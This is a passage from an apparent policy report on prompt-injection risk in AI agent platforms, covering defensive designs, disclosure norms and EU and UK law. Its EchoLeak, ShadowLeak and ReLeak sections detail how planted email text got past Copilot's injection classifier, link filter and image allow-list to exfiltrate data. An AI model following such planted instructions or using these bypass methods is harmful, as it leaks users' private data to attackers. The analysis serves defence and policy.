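The approval also has to apply to exactly what will run. In an early version of Jing's system, an agent could get a file approved, change it and then run the changed version. Two of seven such tricks deleted a test file. After Jing tied each approval to the exact contents of the file, none of the seven worked. Jing also found that an approval could sometimes be reused, and fixed this by making each one valid only once.

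### Which designs are ready

Sandboxing and short-lived, narrow credentials are mature enough to demand of any platform whose agents run commands or use credentials. Both rest on decades of ordinary security engineering, and neither requires the platform's maker to predict what an attacker will write. Switching off tools that a task doesn't need is nearly as mature. It did not measurably reduce utility on the AgentDojo benchmark, although the test used one older model and predictable tasks.

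Further demands depend on the kind of agent. A customer service chatbot or a program that sorts invoices does a narrow job with well-defined tools, so it is reasonable to expect its maker to use an action selector, a fixed plan or separate models for separate documents. A maker that builds such a product on a general-purpose agent with every tool switched on takes an unnecessary risk.

Office assistants such as the mailbox agent fall in between. Their tools have clear meanings, so a maker can apply a rule like CaMeL's to a few high-risk actions: payments, password changes and messages to new recipients. Tracking every value through every task is not ready to be a general requirement, because the measured losses in the agent's usefulness range from a few percentage points to more than half.

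Coding agents often have to follow instructions they find as they work, such as those in a software library's documentation, so a plan fixed in advance suits them badly. Their most important protections are the sandbox, the list of permitted destinations, and keeping secret keys out of the files they can read.

A general browser agent can't work from a short list of destinations. For agents that operate a screen, the best design reduces performance by over 40%. The realistic requirement for both is the Rule of Two, under which the agent can either visit any site while logged out of the user's accounts or use the accounts while a person watches.

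## Disclosing a weakness that cannot be patched

Sandboxes and narrow permissions leave a hijacked agent with fewer ways to do damage, but researchers keep finding ways that the maker missed. They usually report these flaws privately to the maker and publish them after a fix or an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Its norms developed around flaws that a maker can fix permanently.

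### The steps and the reasons for them

1. **Private report.** The finder tells only the maker, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw while customers are still exposed.
2. **Deadline.** The finder sets a date for publication, often 90 days after the report. Without one, a maker could leave the flaw alone indefinitely, since no customer would know to complain.
3. **Fix.** The maker releases a patch, or changes its own servers if the product runs there.
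4. **Publication.** The finder describes the flaw and the maker usually gives it a CVE number, its entry in the public catalogue. Customers can check whether they were exposed, other makers can look for the same mistake, and the finder gets credit.

Publishing a flaw is safe in this scheme because the fix comes first. A customer who has installed the patch is not put at risk when attackers read how the flaw worked.

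### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office applications, is the best-documented test of these norms on an agent platform. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that researchers at Aim Security, a startup, spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. By January 2025 they could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email.

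The employee didn't have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot searched the mailbox and company files for relevant text and could retrieve the attacker's email. To make this more likely, the researchers divided the email into sections that looked like guides to common office topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's own account of how the email then got past four protections.

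| Microsoft's protection | How the researchers got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that screens incoming text for injections | They addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | They used a less common way of writing a link, which the filter didn't recognise |
| A list of sites from which the Copilot page may load images | They used a Teams address on the list, which fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf |
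| References to the sources of an answer | The email said that nobody should refer to it, for compliance reasons |

The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive item in the text it was working with into the address of an image. The browser loaded the image automatically, so the data reached the attacker's server as soon as the answer appeared. Anything in the model's context was at risk, including the chat history and any emails or files Copilot had fetched.

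Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in "a dozen different products". Copilot had been one of them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot retrieve data from the inbox and hide it in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed it that July. EchoLeak removed the need for a click.

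Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the fix on its own servers that month. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw publicly on June 11. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" and that the fix took that long partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. A strict 90-day deadline would have expired by the start of May, but Aim chose to wait for the complete fix.

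The process worked by the old norms. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft said the flaw had affected none of them. Microsoft also published a CVE record, which CISA's pledge wouldn't have required, but the record is brief. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the entry with some commentary, gives a one-sentence description in which an "Ai command injection" lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. A customer couldn't learn from that sentence which data had been exposed or for how long.

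*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Microsoft began removing the unusual links and embedded images from outside messages, which closed the attack route. Microsoft also added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. But by default, Copilot apparently kept reading strangers' emails alongside internal files. Gruss called this mixing of trusted and untrusted data the basic design flaw, and said that removing it would require either ad hoc controls or a new design.

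In 2026, researchers at another security company, Varonis, found two more ways to steal data from Microsoft's Copilot products. Then, on December 3, the EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click. Cato had reported all three flaws between July 29 and August 20, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates of the fixes.

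| How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Copilot's code tool got around its network limits and sent the data directly | September 17 |
| Copilot saved a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background processing later opened | November 11 |
| Copilot's answer contained an image, which Microsoft's Bing service fetched | November 15 |

The Bing route closely resembles the Teams route of 2025 because in both, a Microsoft service fetched the attacker's address. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia had published in full. Checking every service on that list for the same behaviour might have revealed the Bing route a year earlier, although Bing may have changed in the meantime. The other two routes depended on Copilot's ability to write files and run code. The researchers believe that "too little progress has been made".

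### Where the norms stop working

Publishing a route for leaking data can help attackers even after it is closed, because the planted text may work again once they find another way to get data out. Researchers who reported a data leak in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, got a fix within two months, according to a post from the Cloud Security Alliance. Their tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised their particular injection. If so, a reworded version might have worked the day after they published. This is a reason to withhold the exact wording of an injection for longer than the description of the route, but not a good reason to keep the route secret, since the attack class has been public since 2022 and other makers need the details.

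A private report to one vendor also leaves the others uninformed. Gruss thought EchoLeak's pattern could apply to Salesforce's Agentforce and to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Aim hoped publication would make other vendors "wake up", but publication came only in June. That same month, researchers reported a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, to OpenAI. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a hidden passage in an email made ChatGPT's research agent collect inbox data and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could find no trace of it on its own machines. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. Telling every vendor at once would have warned them sooner, but an unfixed flaw is more likely to leak when more people know about it.

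Because an injection's results vary, it is hard to reproduce and its fix is even harder to check. A memory flaw usually crashes the same program on the same input every time, but an injection might work in only three attempts out of fifty, so a maker that tries it twice may close the report as impossible to reproduce. After a fix, even if 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 3%, because an injection with a 3% success rate has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.97^100). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Those tests cover only one wording of the injection and one version of the model, which the maker may replace a month later.

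People also disagree about how serious these flaws are. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called SearchLeak, one of its two findings, critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, and the database scored it 7.5 because it judged that the attack needed no interaction. The ratings for both flaws differed for reasons other than what the attacks could steal.

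A more basic dispute is whether a successful injection is a flaw at all. A maker can argue that everyone knows models sometimes follow planted text, so it learns nothing from one more example. Makers that pay for reports through bug bounties have set different rules on which injections qualify. When Google opened a separate programme for its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and injections that only affected a chatbot's answers, but paid for attacks that leaked a victim's data or changed something in the victim's account. OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, covered planted text that hijacks a user's agent if the attack worked at least half the time. Microsoft has assigned CVE numbers and severity scores to data-stealing injections in Copilot, as it would for any other vulnerability.

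Google's rule is the most useful of these because it depends on harm. If an attacker ends up with data or powers they had no right to, the maker could have narrowed the route they used. OpenAI's threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it leaves out attacks that matter. An injection that works one time in five would empty about 200 mailboxes if an attacker sent it to 1,000.

### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

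Disclosure by researchers is mostly voluntary, but since September 11, 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the timetable.

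| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Notification with a first assessment | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

A maker files each report once on a shared platform, which passes it to a national incident response team, the teams in other countries where the product is available, and ENISA. In exceptional circumstances, the first team may delay passing the information on. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a guide for makers, describes the report as public, but ENISA's factsheet describes a confidential channel between makers and authorities. Article 14 separately requires the maker to inform affected users.

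Suppose a criminal sends the invoice with the hidden passage to 100,000 users of the mail assistant, and an engineer at the maker discovers at nine on Tuesday that the attack has been stealing correspondence. If Article 14 applies, the early warning is due by nine on Wednesday and the fuller notification by nine on Friday. If the maker closes the route the attack used on the following Monday, the final report is due within two weeks of that day. Several parts of the duty fit this case badly, even though the deadlines look manageable.

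The first difficulty is whether the Act covers the assistant. The Act covers a product's cloud services if the maker designed them, or had them designed, and the product needs them for one of its functions. An assistant that runs on the maker's servers but works inside an installed office suite should qualify, but one that is only a website may not. Under the recitals, cloud services designed outside the maker's responsibility fall under another law. That could exclude a model the maker rents from another company, even if the attack succeeded because of that model.

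The reporting clock also doesn't start until the maker learns that a vulnerability is being actively exploited. Under the definition Brombach quotes, that requires reliable evidence that an attacker has used the vulnerability against a system without its owner's permission. The criminal's campaign easily meets this definition, but the victims received a correct list of invoices, so they had little reason to suspect an attack. If the maker doesn't record what its agents read, it may never learn of the attack and never have to report it. The duty therefore gives makers a reason to keep poor logs unless another rule requires good ones.

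The hardest question is what counts as the vulnerability. The Act's definition includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a threat can exploit, which is wide enough to cover a model's general tendency to follow planted text. On that reading, every campaign exploits the same vulnerability, and the maker could argue that its first report covered all later campaigns. The final report would also have no clear due date, because no corrective measure exists. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) describes the trigger for that date more fully, as a corrective "or mitigating" measure. A filter that blocks this one email would probably count, so a maker could file its final report while a reworded email still worked.

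Treating each route as a separate vulnerability makes more sense. The passage in the invoice is then only the means of attack, and the reportable weakness is that the assistant can send bank correspondence to a stranger without asking anyone. The maker can fix that weakness, and a second campaign through a different route would need a new report. Authorities could say so in guidance without changing the law.

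Article 14 wouldn't have applied to EchoLeak or ReLeak, because nobody knew of any exploitation of either flaw. For the same reason, it doesn't cover most public injection flaws. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, anyone may file a voluntary report on the same platform, so researchers could use it to warn authorities about a pattern that affects many products.

There is little experience to judge from so far. Brombach wrote eight days before the deadline that the platform wasn't yet available. On September 14, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that it had launched. Nearly three months after the duty began, there seems to be no public count of reports, let alone of those involving prompt injection.

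### Better reports and safer reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three changes to how outsiders report flaws in general-purpose AI: a standard report form, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for sending a report to every company the flaw affects. The shared system would address the delay that other vendors faced with EchoLeak.

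A standard form for reporting prompt injection should ask for the planted text, the model version, the tools and permissions that were switched on, everything the model received before it acted, and the number of attempts and successes. It should also ask what the attacker gained, which would help settle whether the report describes a flaw. The form should record the planted text separately from the route the attack took, so that the maker can check whether the route is closed even if the original wording no longer works.

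A shared database could then group reports by route across products. The CVE catalogue isn't good at this, because each record describes a flaw in a particular product. EchoLeak is listed under CWE-74, a general category for injection flaws, and another maker couldn't learn from its record to check which trusted services will fetch an outside address. An entry for that pattern would have been useful to any company whose assistant displays images. It would also be useful to attackers, so the database would need a private stage in which makers could check their products before publication.

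Researchers take a legal risk when they look for such flaws. The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, or from closing the account of someone whose test messages break its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore asks AI companies to promise good-faith researchers that they will do neither. The promise should cover someone who plants an injection in their own test mailbox, but not someone who steals data by sending the injection to strangers and reading what comes back.

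### More reports than people can check

Makers had many other defects to fix in 2026. As Zabierek and Lord noted in November, AI tools are finding many in software already on sale. CVE numbers roughly indicate the volume. EchoLeak's number, published in June 2025, ends in 32711, while the number for ReLeak's Bing flaw ends in 124115. These are consistent with a large increase, though they aren't counts, since the catalogue issues numbers in blocks and EchoLeak's came earlier in its year than ReLeak's did.

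Some reports are worthless. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced that it would stop paying for reports after a flood of poor ones, many written with AI. Accurate reports also take time, since someone has to confirm each flaw, fix it and test the fix.

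Injection reports are especially laborious to check because the maker has to run each attack many times. Software can automate most of that work if the report includes the full set-up, which is another reason for a standard form. Public records can also lag behind fixes. When Faisal wrote about ReLeak on December 5, two of its three CVE numbers were still reserved, with no description, although Microsoft had completed its fixes almost three weeks earlier.

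The flood also weakens the case for long deadlines. If an AI tool helped a researcher find a route, an attacker with a similar tool may find it during the same 90 days. But a shorter deadline only helps if the maker can meet it. Microsoft took 28 to 50 days to fix ReLeak's code-tool flaw and 87 to 109 days to fix the Bing flaw. A maker that can't repair a route quickly can often switch off the feature behind it until the repair is ready. Amazon went further and permanently stopped its Q assistant from displaying links.

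### Telling buyers what remains

Customers can learn from CVE records which routes a maker has closed, but the usual process doesn't inform them of the risk that remains when every known route is closed. For an agent platform, that risk never reaches zero. A maker could describe it in a notice of residual risk and give the notice to buyers before they buy the product. For a well-designed version of the mail assistant, the notice might contain the following.

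| The notice should state | For the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| How an attack works | Anyone who can email the user can hide instructions that the assistant will sometimes follow |
| What the agent can reach | All mail in the user's account |
| What ordinary code prevents | Sending anything to a new address without approval, whatever the assistant has read |
| What can still go wrong | A false summary, a false account number, or private data sent to an existing contact |
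| How the maker tested it | Who attacked it, what they knew about the defences, how many attempts they made and how many worked |
| What a buyer can switch off | Reading mail from outside the organisation, and what the assistant can no longer do without it |
| How to investigate | Where to find the record of what the assistant read and did, and whom to contact |

The third and fourth rows matter most because they separate what holds under any attack from what depends on the model. A notice that says only that AI can make mistakes or that users should be careful omits both. The maker should also update the notice when it adds a tool. Copilot's ability to run code gave attackers a new way to get data out, and a buyer who had accepted the risks of an assistant that could only search and answer had not accepted that risk.

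The main objection to a warning is that it shifts the burden back to users, which secure by design was supposed to end. EchoLeak supports this objection. According to Ravia, as far as Aim knew, no setting or change in users' behaviour could have prevented the attack, so a warning would have left customers to choose between accepting the risk and not using Copilot. Reddy and Gujral recommend teaching users that outside content can steer an assistant and that they should be sceptical of unexpected links. In EchoLeak, however, the data had leaked before the user could read the answer. Their suggestion that the product should mark answers that draw on an external source is better, provided that ordinary code adds the mark, because the EchoLeak attackers had told the model not to mention their email.

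A notice still helps buyers who can act on it. A bank could keep outside mail away from the assistant, or choose a competing product whose code prevents more. The notice would also record what the maker knew when it sold the product, making it harder to call a foreseeable theft a surprise. But a maker shouldn't be able to use the notice as a defence when an attacker takes a route that the maker could have closed. The office manager's employer has nobody to read such a document, so its only protection is whatever the maker can truthfully write in the third row.

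## What existing law already requires

From December 11, 2027, Annex I of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Agents that read strangers' text are open to prompt injection, a well-known vulnerability that nobody can remove. Read literally, the Act seems to ban these agents, so a notice of residual risk would not be enough to allow their sale. National authorities can fine a maker that breaches Annex I up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

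### The argument for a ban

The argument has five premises. It relies on the wording of Annex I and on two definitions, all in Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025).

1. The agent platform is a product that the Act covers.
2. Its tendency to follow planted text is a vulnerability under the Act's wide definition.
3. The vulnerability is exploitable, meaning that an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". EchoLeak needed only an email.
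4. The maker knows about it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both conceded.
5. No available measure removes it.

If all five are true, no maker can lawfully put such a platform on the EU market, however much it spends on security.

The European Commission's view of when a maker "knows" about a vulnerability supports the fourth premise. Its draft guidance of March 2026, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), treats an exploitable vulnerability as known once it appears in a public database such as the CVE list. It may also be known if a researcher has reported it privately, the maker's own tests have revealed it, or reliable media have reported it prominently. A maker therefore can't claim ignorance by keeping its test results secret. The draft excludes weaknesses that can be exploited only in a laboratory, but injections have worked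 in products on sale.

### Readings that avoid a ban

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because an attack class is not obviously a vulnerability. Annex I also requires makers to remediate vulnerabilities without delay and, once an update is available, to publish a description of each one they have fixed. No maker could do that for a model's general tendency to follow instructions in text. Prompt injection as a class is also listed in the public catalogue of weakness types, as CWE-1427, and not in the CVE list, which is the one the draft guidance refers to.

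The clause applies to errors that someone has found. People expect a large browser written in C++ to contain memory errors, for example, but they don't generally read the Act as banning it.

The comparison is imperfect. An attacker has to find a memory error before using it, but can attack an agent with any wording that works, and a maker's own testers often find such wording before launch. Suppose that, a week before launch, testers get the mail assistant to send the bank correspondence to a stranger. They have demonstrated a specific attack route in that product, and there is no obvious reason not to count it as a known exploitable vulnerability. On this reading, the Act allows a maker to sell an agent, but not with an attack route that the maker has found and left open.

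Another reading relies on the introduction to the list in Annex I, under which the requirements apply "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". The draft guidance accordingly calls the duty risk-based. It leaves the maker to decide whether the product can go on sale securely, given how severe the vulnerability is, how easily an attacker could exploit it and what harm would follow.

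The Commission published the final guidance on July 27, 2026. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), it lets a maker weigh the danger of a newly found vulnerability against a genuine reason to fix it slightly later, such as a coming release that would fix several at once. Cost, commercial strategy and the maker's tolerance for risk do not justify a delay by themselves. This assumes that a fix is coming. Freshfields also describes an ENISA playbook that lets a maker accept a vulnerability for a defined period, with a named owner and a review date. A maker could keep renewing its acceptance of prompt injection, but after a few renewals this would amount to a permanent exemption.

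The most useful rule, as summarised from the final guidance in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), is that makers may sell a product only if they have sufficiently addressed the risks they can't eliminate. If available measures can't achieve this, they may have to change the product's design, functionality or intended purpose.

That rule probably prohibits the version of the mail assistant that emailed the bank correspondence. Its maker can't train the model to ignore every hidden passage, but can require approval before the assistant writes to a new address, or remove its ability to send mail. If neither were enough, the maker would have to stop the assistant from reading strangers' mail. This requirement is close to the Rule of Two, except that an authority could enforce it.

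A maker might also argue that the clause is incompatible with the nature of an agent. Orrick reports that the guidance allows for such constraints in complex systems, but makers must then document them, assess the risks and add compensating measures. This would involve much the same work as complying with the clause.

The risk-based reading is the most convincing because it fits the text and avoids a ban that no legislator seems to have intended. Its weakness is that "sufficiently addressed" has no numerical threshold. A maker could argue that a 1% attack success rate is sufficient, an authority could disagree, and so far no rule would settle the dispute.

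### Whether guidance or a standard settles the question

The European Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is non-binding, according to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. None of the published summaries of the guidance mentions prompt injection.

A technical standard might settle it in practice. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker's product is presumed to comply if the maker follows that standard, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* explains. The first standard for the Act, published on November 18, 2026, sets out generic principles, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, and more than 30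 others are in preparation.

Browsers are furthest along among the agent platforms. *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), an August draft from the European standards body ETSI, has one general requirement on known exploitable vulnerabilities and three labelled "MEM", apparently for memory. The labels in its sections on default settings, access control, attack surface and monitoring don't obviously refer to agents either. If the final standard follows this pattern, it will cover memory errors in much more detail than the attack class that nobody can remove.

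### Other demands in Annex I

The debate about known vulnerabilities can distract from requirements that fit agents better. The table shows how each requirement could plausibly apply to the mail assistant, though no authority has confirmed these interpretations.

| What Annex I requires | What it could mean for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| A secure configuration by default | Sending to new addresses is off, or needs approval, on the first day |
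| Protection of data and commands against changes the user hasn't authorised | A stranger's text can't add a step to the manager's task |
| Only the data needed for the intended purpose | A question about invoices doesn't load the bank correspondence |
| A limited attack surface | Tools and connections stay off until a task needs them |
| Less damage from an incident | Ordinary code limits what a hijacked agent can reach and send |
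| Records of relevant internal activity | A log includes what the agent read as well as what it did |

The requirement on commands comes closest to describing prompt injection, although it was probably meant to cover tampering with stored or transmitted instructions. The requirement on records could make up for a weakness in the Act's reporting duty, which gives makers a reason not to find out about attacks. But users may opt out of the recording, and Annex I doesn't specify that a record of "access to" data must include the text itself.

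Makers also have to test their products regularly for as long as they support them, normally at least five years. Orrick notes that they can't just repeat the same tests and have to review whether new threats require new tests. A maker that only reran an old set of injection attacks each quarter would probably fail to meet this requirement.

### Which platforms the Act covers

The Act covers software that runs on the user's side. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the final guidance includes installed apps and browser extensions but excludes web applications used only through a browser, unless they support a covered product's functions. The maker's own cloud services are also covered where the product needs them, as with the reporting duty.

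Two companies could sell the same mail assistant, one as part of an office suite that customers install and the other only as a website. Both versions could run on the same kind of server, use the same model and read the same mailboxes. The stranger's email would work equally well against both, but Annex I would normally apply only to the installed version.

The website's maker still faces some regulation. The recitals of the Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), note that medium-sized and larger cloud providers fall under another EU law, the NIS2 directive. NIS2 requires a company to manage risks to its networks and services, but it has no equivalent of Annex I's list of properties that a product must have before sale. Some makers' cloud services may fall under both laws, an overlap that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European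 Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) lists among the industry's unresolved concerns.

A platform maker that rents its model from another company must still show that its whole product is secure. It can do this only with measures it controls, such as limits on the tools the agent can use.

Another gap is more temporary. Orrick explains that software counts as placed on the market when its maker first supplies that version, and later downloads don't change that date. A maker could therefore release an agent platform in November 2027 and keep selling that version in 2028 without meeting Annex I.

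The exemption ends when the maker substantially modifies the product. Security fixes usually don't count, but other changes may, such as materially altered data flows or new interfaces that outsiders can reach, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Adding a mail-reading agent to an old office suite would very likely qualify. For a product already on the market, only the modified part then has to comply, in this case the agent. Replacing the model behind an existing agent is harder to classify. It depends on whether the new model brings risks that the maker's original assessment didn't foresee, and a maker that changes models every few months could have to reassess this each time.

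### Why browsers and operating systems face stricter assessment

Most makers may assess their own products, but the Act imposes stricter procedures on "important" products, which either protect other products or could harm many devices or users if an attacker took control of them. Operating systems and browsers both count as important because an operating system controls every program on a computer and a browser constantly runs untrusted code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines the categories and expressly includes "browsers with AI agent integration".

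A product's class depends on its core functionality, meaning what it is mainly for. The table applies that test to common agent platforms.

| Platform | Covered by the Act | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Browser with an agent | Yes | Stricter |
| Operating system with an agent | Yes | Stricter |
| Smart speaker or other general home assistant | Yes | Stricter |
| Smartphone with an agent | Yes | Usually ordinary |
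| Installed office suite or coding tool | Yes | Usually ordinary |
| Agent on a website only | Usually not | None |

Under the regulation's recitals, a smartphone stays in the ordinary class because its core functionality is not that of an operating system, even though it contains one. An office suite that embeds a browser also stays in the ordinary class.

This test made sense when a product's main purpose was a fair guide to the damage it could do, but main purpose is a worse guide for products with agents. The mail assistant combines private data, strangers' text and a way to send messages. Because it is part of an office suite, its maker may assess it without outside review, while a simple browser with no agent faces a stricter procedure.

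Even for browsers, the stricter procedure may not apply to the agent. Makers of browsers and operating systems can avoid an outside assessment by applying a harmonised standard. Orrick reports that if the standard covers only the core functionality, the maker may still assess the whole product itself, provided it adds measures for risks from other functions. If the browser standard leaves out agents, a maker could follow it for page rendering and encryption and assess the agent's security itself.

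By March 2026, a participant in W3C, the web's main standards body, had asked whether the definition of a browser includes "agentic things" and overlaps with the AI Act (*Web and CRA minutes*, 2026). The implementing regulation had already settled that a browser with an agent is still a browser, but the overlap with the AI Act is a separate question.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems only. These include systems intended for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The article covers an agent sold for screening job applications, but not a general mail assistant. An applicant could attack the screening agent by hiding instructions in a CV as a line of white text.

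Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, a description that fits the applicant's trick well. The article also lists attacks that makers should address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, a term that didn't exist when the Commission proposed the law in 2021. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, protection must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risk, so a successful injection wouldn't by itself prove that the maker broke the law.

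The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates: December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. For the first group, Article 15 will start to apply nine days before Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act.

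Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that also falls under that Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if its maker shows that it meets Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act. The maker still has to meet Article 15's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness. Relying on Annex I avoids duplicate work, but it also means that the uncertainty about known vulnerabilities affects compliance with the AI Act. A high-risk agent that exists only as a website can't use this route and has to satisfy Article 15 directly.

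Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test those models against attack and protect them from theft. These duties do not cover the mailbox or payment system that another company connects to the model.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other laws that apply at the same time, including the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Data Act. The GDPR requires organisations that handle personal data to secure it. If the stolen bank correspondence contained personal data, the office manager's employer might be held responsible for the theft, even though it could do little to prevent it.

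### Paying for harm after the sale

The revised Product Liability Directive makes the maker of a defective product pay for certain kinds of harm it causes, without the victim having to prove negligence. It sets no security requirements that a maker must meet before sale. The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, a year before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud, so it covers an agent available only through a website.

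A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under its own name. The platform's maker would therefore be liable even if it rented the model. The model's developer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the platform defective. The victim may claim the full amount from either company, so they don't have to work out whose part failed.

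**What makes software defective.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's interaction with other products, and cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. If a claimant shows that a product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once Annex I applies, an authority's finding that a maker left a known attack route open could therefore help victims in court.

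Freshfields explains that a maker that can still update its software after the sale generally remains responsible for defects its updates introduce, and for defects caused by its failure to supply a security update. The rule on missing updates is less helpful to a victim of prompt injection, because no update removes the cause. A lawyer could still argue that the maker should have supplied an update that closed the route the attack used.

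**A known risk is not a defence.** A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022, which weakens this defence even if the defect can't be fixed. Makers can't use contract terms to exclude their liability, and the directive's recitals add that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim.

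A maker's better argument is that the product wasn't defective, because no reasonable person expects an agent to resist every prompt injection. This argument could succeed for a well-designed platform. It would be much weaker if the maker had let an agent make payments based solely on a stranger's email when competitors' products required approval.

The directive still wouldn't help in the mailbox case. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The stranger copied a firm's correspondence without destroying anything. A private person couldn't have claimed for that either, because a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't enough. If a hijacked agent deleted a family's photographs, the directive would cover the loss. The most common injections steal data, so most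 of their victims would have to rely on contracts, data protection law or national liability rules.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied since April 29, 2024. It bans shared default passwords on connected consumer devices and requires makers to publish a contact for security reports and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. Companies that break the law can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. It covers smartphones and smart speakers but excludes most laptops and desktop computers, as well as software that people buy separately. None of the three requirements limits what an embedded agent can do, so an agent on a compliant phone could still forward its owner's email to a stranger.

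The government's guidance on AI addresses the problem much more directly. Under its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, developers should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. If they find a threat they can't resolve, they should tell the organisations that run the system, which should in turn inform users. But the code is voluntary, and users who are warned may still face a risk they can't control.

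The code became the basis for an ETSI standard, EN 304 223. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that the standard names indirect prompt injection among the threats that call for tailored defences. Neither EU law mentions this attack. A maker that follows EN 304 223 doesn't automatically gain a presumption of compliance with either law. The standard will probably have its main effect through buyers who write it into their contracts.

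### The United States

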